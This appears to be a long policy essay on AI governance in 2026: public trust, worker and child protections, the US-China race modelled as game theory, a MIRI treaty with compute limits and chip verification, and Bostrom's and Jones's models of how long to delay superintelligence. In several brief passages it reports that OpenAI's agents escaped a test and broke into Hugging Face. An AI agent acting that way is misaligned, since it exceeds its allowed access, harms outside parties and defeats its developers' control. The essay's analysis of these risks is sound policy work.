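The general argument is persuasive, but some of the evidence for it is weak. A factory owner can buy robots whatever the public thinks of AI. Klaassen and McDonald say that Agent Hospital, a Chinese system, treats thousands of patients a day with 93% accuracy, but in the 2024 research that introduced it, language models simulated both the patients and the doctors. They also attribute Chinese trust partly to decades of new technology visibly improving people's lives. If that is right, trust comes from good experiences as much as from safeguards, and a country that waits for the public to trust AI before using it might wait a long time.

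The bigger disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, because the first country to achieve it might pull so far ahead that other countries' use of AI in hospitals or ports would not matter. Mallaby calls this idea the "singularity delusion." In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast recorded in June 2026, he argues that even a brilliant model would be held back by the need for customers' consent to use their data, disputes over liability, and shortages of chips and power. Banks and armies do face those obstacles, but OpenAI's agents were not slowed by them when they broke into Hugging Face a few weeks later. Wide adoption probably matters more for economic growth than having the most advanced model, but a few people with the best model could do a great deal of damage, or prevent it, even if nobody else adopted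 AI.

### The AI trilemma

In "The AI Trilemma," an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Mallaby argues that governments want national security, economic security and societal security but can't maximize all three at once. Roughly, these mean that the country is safe from its enemies, its companies keep innovating, and the public isn't frightened or angry.

Two of the goals can conflict. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration realized that Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks serious enough to threaten the financial system, and it took control of who could use the model. That protected banks from attackers but kept other businesses from a product they might have bought. An open-weight model lets a small company run AI cheaply, but a criminal can run it too. A firm that replaces half its clerks with AI may become more productive but also turn the rest of the town against the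 technology.

Taken literally, though, the trilemma doesn't establish much, because hardly anyone can maximize three different things at once. A family can't maximize its savings, its vacations and the size of its house. A government needs to know whether the next step toward one goal would set back the others, and often it would not. For example, Mallaby himself wants a federal authority to test frontier models before release and block dangerous ones, as regulators do with drugs and airplanes. That would make attacks less likely and reassure the public, though it would cause some delay for a handful of companies. Klaassen and McDonald would say the economy gains as well, because more people would use what the companies released.

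A rule that protects people by keeping AI out creates a real tradeoff, which public trust can't remove. Hawley supports technology that helps commercial drivers but opposes replacing them. Keeping human drivers would protect their jobs but make freight more expensive than it needs to be, and if driverless trucks proved safer, it would also mean more deaths.

Someone with different priorities would also choose different corners for the triangle. Social Europe's are democracy, control and competitiveness. Mallaby describes the public's place in his version as something to "quell," a word Hawley would object to. In Hawley's view, public anger is how citizens tell their government that it has chosen wrongly, and officials who calm people down without changing course have misunderstood it.

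### What the view asks for

Many of these demands would hardly slow frontier AI development. A company could obey a law on chatbots for children and start its next training run the same day. Others would keep the technology from proceeding until a condition is met, and these make the view a position on how fast AI should advance.

The AFL-CIO wants employers to negotiate with unions before they introduce AI. It also asks for advance notice of job cuts, income support, human review of automated decisions about pay, hiring and firing, and the right for workers to override an AI system in dangerous situations without punishment. Unions have begun negotiating protections into their contracts because federal oversight is light, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.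 For everyone else, Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) describes a letter asking for a federal law that would act as "a floor, not a ceiling," leaving states free to go further.

Hawley would go further and reserve some jobs for people, including dispensing medication and arguing in court. UnHerd (2025) reported that his list also included giving medical advice. This is one of his weaker ideas, because a patient who lives four hours from the nearest specialist would gain little from a rule that protected the specialist's job. Just Security suggests using AI diagnosis in communities with too few specialists.

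The demands about children have the most support. Hawley often tells the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him on how to do it and discouraged him from telling them he was struggling. Under Hawley's GUARD Act, a company could face criminal charges if its chatbot made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves (Hawley 2026, *Hawley Op-Ed*). The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 22–0 in April. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee has since advanced four more bills, covering chatbots and addictive design, which clash with a House package that several senators consider "toothless."

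In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against a moral panic. She says states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills, many of which copy the age checks and blanket bans that she considers ineffective for social media. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The GUARD Act's penalties for encouraging self-harm fit her approach fairly well, but its restrictions on AI companions for children are closer to what she opposes.

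Hawley announced a bill in September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a hearing on the idea, at which Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended *strict liability* for developers. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's emergency room, a recklessness rule would require the hospital to show that the developer ignored a serious risk, and a company in OpenAI's position would reply that it had put controls in place. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Ohm also thinks courts are more prepared for such cases than people assume, because judges have long adapted old liability principles to new products. Criminal law is harder to adapt, since hacking statutes can require proof of intent and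 legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind.

The clearest case for setting conditions first comes from the communities that host data centers. In Festus, Missouri, hundreds of residents filled a school gymnasium to question a $6 billion data center. The city council approved it anyway, and within weeks voters removed every member who was up for reelection. Hawley would bar companies from building more data centers until they agree to supply their own power and protect local electricity rates and water. A rich company could meet those terms, so they would probably raise the cost of new computing power more than they reduced the amount of it. Some localities have instead halted construction.

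This camp is divided over AI in schools. Just Security calls for teaching Americans about AI from an early age, partly because the military and intelligence agencies can't find enough people who understand it. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want Google to explain its practice of marketing to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026). A school could satisfy both demands by teaching how AI works without giving every pupil a chatbot. But it would need teachers who could do that, and about a quarter of American teachers think AI does more harm than good in class.

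### Whose values, and who protects them

Accelerationists reply that a country can only live by its values if it stays strong enough to defend them. The Cipher Brief's *America’s Moonshot Moment in AI* argues that Xi Jinping wants to use technological dominance to shape how the world is governed and to limit individual freedom. On this view, American labor law would offer little protection if he succeeded. Republicans at Hawley's hearing made the same point. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country had to keep innovating to avoid falling behind China.

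The reply works as an objection to rules that would hold back the whole industry, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot may discuss suicide with a 14-year-old, or who pays when an agent crashes a hospital's computers. Leading in a technology also doesn't determine how a country uses it at home. American companies led the world in social media, and Hawley's complaints about children and chatbots are largely about what the same industry did with that lead. The Cipher Brief's essay also defines the contest as a race for adoption, which gives its readers a reason to care whether Americans want the product.

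The other objection, which is harder for the institutions-first camp to answer, is that people disagree about values and can use the same words to support opposite policies. The Cipher Brief invokes "human dignity" to call for faster adoption, while Hawley invokes the dignity of the individual to call for limits. Unions want the law to stop algorithms from discriminating by race or gender, while the Trump administration has told agencies not to buy models with what it considers ideological bias. Both would say they are defending American values. Hawley grounds his values in a covenant under God, which many of the people he wants to protect don't accept.

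His allies can answer that they don't need to agree on reasons. Bannon and Rice signed the same declaration, and a committee that agrees on little voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act. This is a good defense of specific rules, but it doesn't help much with the broader demand that AI wait until the country's institutions are ready. A legislator can argue about a 90-day notice period and a judge can enforce it, but nobody has said what a ready court or school would look like. Without such a test, a politician who wanted to stop AI forever, or to hold up only the companies that had opposed him, could also use the demand.

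## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

People who argue against slowing down almost always bring up China. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* as an example of a mistake they think is widespread in American policy.

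His warning depends on four claims: Chinese companies are close behind, China is pursuing the same goal, it would keep going if America slowed, and a lead of a few months brings lasting power. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are close, but much weaker evidence for the other three claims. Losing the lead would be a disaster only if all four are true.

### How close Chinese companies are

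In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. The tests covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

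Part of the difference comes from whether the tests are public or private. Questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data, and developers like to report the tests they do well on. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind, than on public ones, where they were 4 to 6 months behind.

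Some other estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. That is a rough guide to China's position, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a proprietary model first reaching a score and the public release of the weights of a model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had beaten it. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model appears, so the figure depends a lot on the date of measurement.

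| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that included private ones | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days |

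Three to eight months is a fair summary of the US lead in models that the public can use. The real gap may be wider, since in November Anthropic had an unreleased model well ahead of anything it sold, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Months are also an inconsistent measure of the lead because progress is speeding up, so three months now means a larger gap in capability than it did a year ago.

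If both countries are now advancing equally fast, and American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies carried on as before, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a three-month lead would last six. If American companies stopped completely, the lead would disappear in half that time. Even supporters of a halt accept that a Chinese company would catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that an American pause might last around six months before that happened. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence from being built too soon, and the estimate is one reason its researchers want China to stop as well.

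The worry about China is a strong objection to a long halt by America alone, but a weaker one to a single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes, which would shorten the American lead by at most 90 days and probably less. That estimate assumes that Chinese companies would advance at the same speed whatever American companies did. The assumption is doubtful because Chinese companies have fewer good chips and learn from American models.

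### Chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's H200, which requires a license. They have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending the administration's chip policy, said they were "probably many years behind" in that effort.

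Washington has both loosened and tightened that policy this year. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how it eased controls on the H200 and some mid-range chips around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In November it closed a large loophole that had let Chinese companies rent banned chips over the internet from data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements.

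Export controls have not stopped China from catching up. DW says China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind while the controls were in force. Arbel and Tokson think that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese companies to look for better algorithms, and that OpenAI helped them in 2024 by showing how much a better algorithm could achieve. But it is hard to know how close those companies would be now if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

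Chip controls and a slowdown work well together, because American companies could spend the extra lead time from the controls on testing. Amodei has long argued for tighter controls, and Slotkin's plan would end sales of powerful chips to China. A government that refuses to slow down for fear of losing the lead to China, but licenses H200 sales there, is giving up some of that lead to help Nvidia's business.

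### Would followers who copy slow down too?

In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented more than 16 million such exchanges by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese models narrow the gap. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

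Events since the summer offer a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defenses against it, and for more than two months Chinese developers released nothing that attracted much attention. Some people in China took the lull as proof that the country's models had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the commentator She Zongming (2026) calls a direct counterexample in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The new model refutes the claim that Chinese progress is all distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributes, because Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected from American models before the defenses went up. Moonshot had already credited the previous model's gains to its own architecture, but a company accused of copying will naturally credit its own engineers.

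Followers can also learn from a model without copying its answers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Whether an American slowdown would also slow these followers depends on what American companies held back. Delaying releases would leave followers with less to copy, but if American companies slowed only their internal research and kept releasing models on schedule, followers would have as much to copy as before, at least for a while. Distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not much beyond it, because there would be no stronger model to learn from. Once they caught up, Chinese companies would have to rely on their own research and a smaller supply of chips. An American pause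 is therefore more likely to let China catch up than to let it pull far ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Chinese companies would still make progress without anyone to follow, but it is weak evidence of how fast.

### What China is trying to build

China's government describes its AI aims differently than the Trump administration does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention superintelligence or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The plan aims to spread AI through industry, which is where some American strategists would prefer the United States to compete. In its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Beijing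 has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a crash program would probably require.

Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the think tanks that shaped Washington's fear of losing a race to AGI. That makes the article's criticism of the idea of a race somewhat more credible, since it reflects poorly on that funder.

Official plans are an incomplete guide, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI, although they have far less money for it than American companies. A Chinese company can reach the frontier even if Beijing never adopts superintelligence as a goal. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for the best American model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Beijing could also change its plans quickly if it came to believe that superintelligence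 was near and would decide the balance of power.

Little direct evidence shows whether China would slow down if America did. Xi Jinping said in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but he has not offered to limit Chinese development. American policy also affects the debate inside China. When the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025, a participant at a conference in Shanghai said its opening line about global dominance made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. By acting on the belief that China will never slow down, Americans may be partly making it true.

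### What a lead is worth to armed forces

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. He is right only if a lead lasts long enough for armed forces to use it.

Some technological leads last much longer than others. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that many of the people who built the first atomic bomb expected a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted decades. According to Arbel and Tokson, this is because stealth aircraft need enormous investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, while advances in AI spread through published papers, products and employees who change jobs. This makes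 a lasting lead in chips more plausible than one in models.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, and the schedule shows how slowly a better model turns into military strength. A memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027, ten months away, for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). On any of the measurements above, Chinese companies will probably have matched today's best public American models before then. A military is likely to gain more from buying enough drones and training people to use them well than from having a model that is three months newer.

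Cyberattacks are different because an army can use a new model to attack a network without building anything first. A few months' lead could help defenders find and fix weaknesses before an enemy's model finds them. Bessent calls the American lead the best defense against Chinese models that he says attackers are already using.

Recursive self-improvement could also turn a three-month lead into one that nobody could overcome. Arbel and Tokson accept that this is possible but expect returns to diminish, with limited chips and electricity slowing everyone. Public evidence since the summer shows no clear sign of a runaway lead. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship model, released in July, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor was 64 days behind. But a runaway lead would probably appear first in models that companies had not released.

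Even a large lead might not let one country dominate the other. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear weapons are not on networks that an AI system could easily disrupt. They also warn that Beijing might strike first if it thought America was about to acquire the means to disarm it. Arbel and Tokson, like Drexel, reason mainly from older weapons, and neither work measures how much a better model adds in combat, so it remains uncertain whether a lead of a few months would decide a war.

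### The race as a game

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about what to do, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a simple game that illustrates this, the United States and China each choose whether to pace or race. Each box shows America's score first, then China's, and higher scores are better.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
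| **America paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China paces. America's expected scores are:

- pacing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. If America thinks there is a 50% chance that China will pace, racing is better, because it is worth 2.5 and pacing is worth 2. At 80%, pacing is better, at 3.2 to 2.8. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both countries prefer pacing together to any other outcome, and each races only because it fears that the other will.

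Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for every value of *p*. Even if America were certain that China would pace, it would do better by racing, which would get it 5 instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies say they face. The crucial question is whether racing alone leaves a country better off than if both had paced.

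Trump thinks whoever wins AI wins. Scher and colleagues disagree, because they believe a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, including its builders. They describe the race as a collective action problem for developers who fear catastrophe, and think political leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. Arbel and Tokson describe a *security dilemma*, in which each country arms to protect itself and the other takes this as a threat. They also think the gains from winning are small and temporary. Drexel doubts that either country will pull far ahead, and argues that agreed controls can serve American interests, as nuclear arms control did. None of these researchers assigns numbers to the payoffs, but their arguments fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma.

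They are probably right about ordinary economic and military competition, in which leads are short and both sides would gain from fewer accidents. The prisoner's dilemma would be a more accurate model if self-improvement gave one country a permanent advantage and that country could control what it had built. The summer's incidents are a reason to doubt that it could maintain such control.

An assurance game can still end in a race, since few people in Washington would put the chance of China pacing at two-thirds. Inspection would make each side more confident that the other was complying, and would limit the damage if the other cheated. If America could detect cheating early enough to start racing again, and this raised its payoff from pacing alone from 0 to 1, pacing would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one-half.

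Repeating the game can also make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats by racing alone gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round. But if the other side then races too, both get 2 instead of 4 in every later round, so cheating is a bad choice for a country that cares about the future. This reasoning fails if the race has an end and the first country to cheat wins permanently.

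### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times this year, and AI has come up each time. After the May meeting in Beijing, Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Bessent wanted to start with keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other nonstate groups. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) welcomed the idea and argued that technical verification could make an agreement work without blind trust. Salvador works at the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, so support for a verified deal with China extends well beyond the pause movement.

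In September, at the White House, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name does not mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

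Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions," which is a looser rule. If a general ordered an attack and a drone chose its own target, the drone would probably break the first rule but might satisfy the second. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Another meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

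If American agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But OpenAI took days to realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Washington can't warn Beijing about an attack it doesn't know about. Public statements also don't explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

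*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. The talks show that the two governments can agree on small things while they compete, but give little reason yet to expect that either would slow down because the other did.

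### A treaty and how to check it

The MIRI researchers have drafted a far more demanding agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from advancing toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, and other countries would join over time. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty's limits depend on how many computing operations a company uses to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a company would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it would need neither. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow.

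Inspectors could check these limits because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are harder to hide than software. Verification would have several parts:

- *Finding existing chips.* Governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and could demand inspections of suspicious sites.
- *Tracking new chips.* Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory.
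- *Checking how companies use them.* Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, to make sure that a data center was running old models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
- *Watching research.* Governments would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training used only approved methods.

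Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over two months. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. The research restrictions are its most intrusive feature and probably the hardest to enforce.

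The researchers acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead and some of AI's benefits, expose secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. They also acknowledge that monitoring can detect secret violations but can't stop a country from openly withdrawing. If one did, the coalition would impose sanctions and, if those failed, take stronger measures to disrupt that country's AI project.

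A recent case of suspected chip smuggling suggests how hard a treaty would be to enforce. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the criminal case was still unresolved in November 2026. Tang reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Under a treaty, a government that found a violation might also overlook it to protect the relationship. China's effort to make its own chips would make enforcement harder still, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as the records of American and allied suppliers.

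Pacing would be harder to verify than this treaty. An inspector enforcing a halt only has to confirm that no large training run is under way. Under pacing, large runs would be legal, and the inspector would have to judge whether a Chinese company's new model had helped build the next one too soon. That judgment is difficult even inside an American company that has invited evaluators in. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier to check across borders than a limit on the rate of progress, though size is a less accurate measure of capability.

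Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Some measures that fit this first stage have already been adopted or proposed for other reasons. The November chip rule makes overseas data centers identify certain customers, and senators have proposed tracking advanced chips after export. But these measures let Washington watch China, and China would want to inspect American data centers in return.

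## What waiting costs and what it buys

Waiting would have a downside even if China waited too. If more advanced AI could cure diseases, some people would die before the cures arrived. If it could also kill everyone, a delay might prevent that, provided developers used the time to get better at controlling it. Economists and philosophers have modeled this trade-off, and their conclusions range from launching immediately to waiting for decades. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

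### A break-even calculation

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose a future AI system would prevent all of those deaths but might kill everyone when its developers switched it on. Waiting a year would cost 62 million lives. It would save, on average, 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The two are equal when the reduction is

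62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points.

For people now alive, a one-year wait would be worth it if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, which is still extremely optimistic, a cut of 0.076 percentage points would be enough. For a single 90-day wait, the cuts needed are about a quarter as large, 0.19 points in the first case and 0.019 in the second.

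Even these small thresholds rule out some positions. If AI would prevent every death, someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% can't justify a year's delay this way, because removing the whole risk would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

The calculation also treats all lives alike, although most of the people who die in a given year are old. Suppose the people AI saved would each gain 10 years, while the average person alive has 40 years to lose. The one-year threshold would then fall from 0.76 points to 0.19. If AI could also reverse aging, an 80-year-old would have about as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.76. So the harm from waiting depends heavily on whether AI would let people live much longer.

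### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped persuade many people that AI could be catastrophic, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence went well, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

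If the only choices were launching now or never, and *x* were the chance that launching killed everyone, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the delays that maximize life expectancy:

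| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress favors launching early because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

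Bostrom's results depend on a death rate that is too high for short delays. His model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people live another 40 years on average. But only 0.76% of the world's population actually dies each year, because most people are far from old age. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. With the actual death rate, it is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take roughly a decade instead of eight months.

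If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for much less. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 1% a year, this discounting changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. A much better quality of life after superintelligence favors an earlier launch. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would call for launching sooner.

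In Bostrom's more detailed model, the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study that system directly. He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. A 20% risk would drop to about 14% in the first few months and to about 10% a year later. Many of the recommended pauses end exactly when one of these periods ends, so their lengths mostly reflect how long he assumed each period would last.

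The general idea of pausing late is more convincing than the exact durations, and it favors the 60-to-90-day wait over an immediate halt to training. But the model counts danger only at launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a developer can't assume a system will do no harm before it is deployed.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that counting life-years leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children's happiness and whether humanity survives them. One reader added that an AI that did not kill everyone could still leave most people in permanent servitude. Another asked why the main analysis gave so little attention to ordinary medical research as a way to extend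 life.

Bostrom replied that he wanted to work out what considering only existing people implied, and would not argue that it was the correct view. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait better. He writes in his paper that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

### What growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones started with economic growth instead of medicine. In the simpler of his two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI would make people 10% richer each year but would also carry a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. To compare the two, he uses the value people place on staying alive. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI as long as

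yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth.

At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should go ahead. At 2%, it rises to 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, but in his example a one-point disagreement about the risk reverses the decision.

Even at a 1% annual risk, society should eventually stop running the AI, because people value their lives more as they get richer. When it should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer if they survived, but they would have a one-in-three chance of not surviving. If consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, society might stop after four and a half years,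 with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%.

In Jones's other model, people take a one-time risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. *Risk aversion* here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At values of 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life.

| Risk aversion | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
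|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the model, with risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth is not worth a 10% chance of extinction. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes a far larger risk acceptable, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more consumption but a lot from another century of life.

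Jones and Bostrom are therefore closer than their cutoffs of 5% and 97% suggest. If AI adds only 20 years of life, Bostrom's cutoff is 33%, near Jones's 29% for a halved death rate. Both models support acceleration much more strongly if AI extends lives than if it only makes people richer, but neither provides evidence that AI will extend lives that much.

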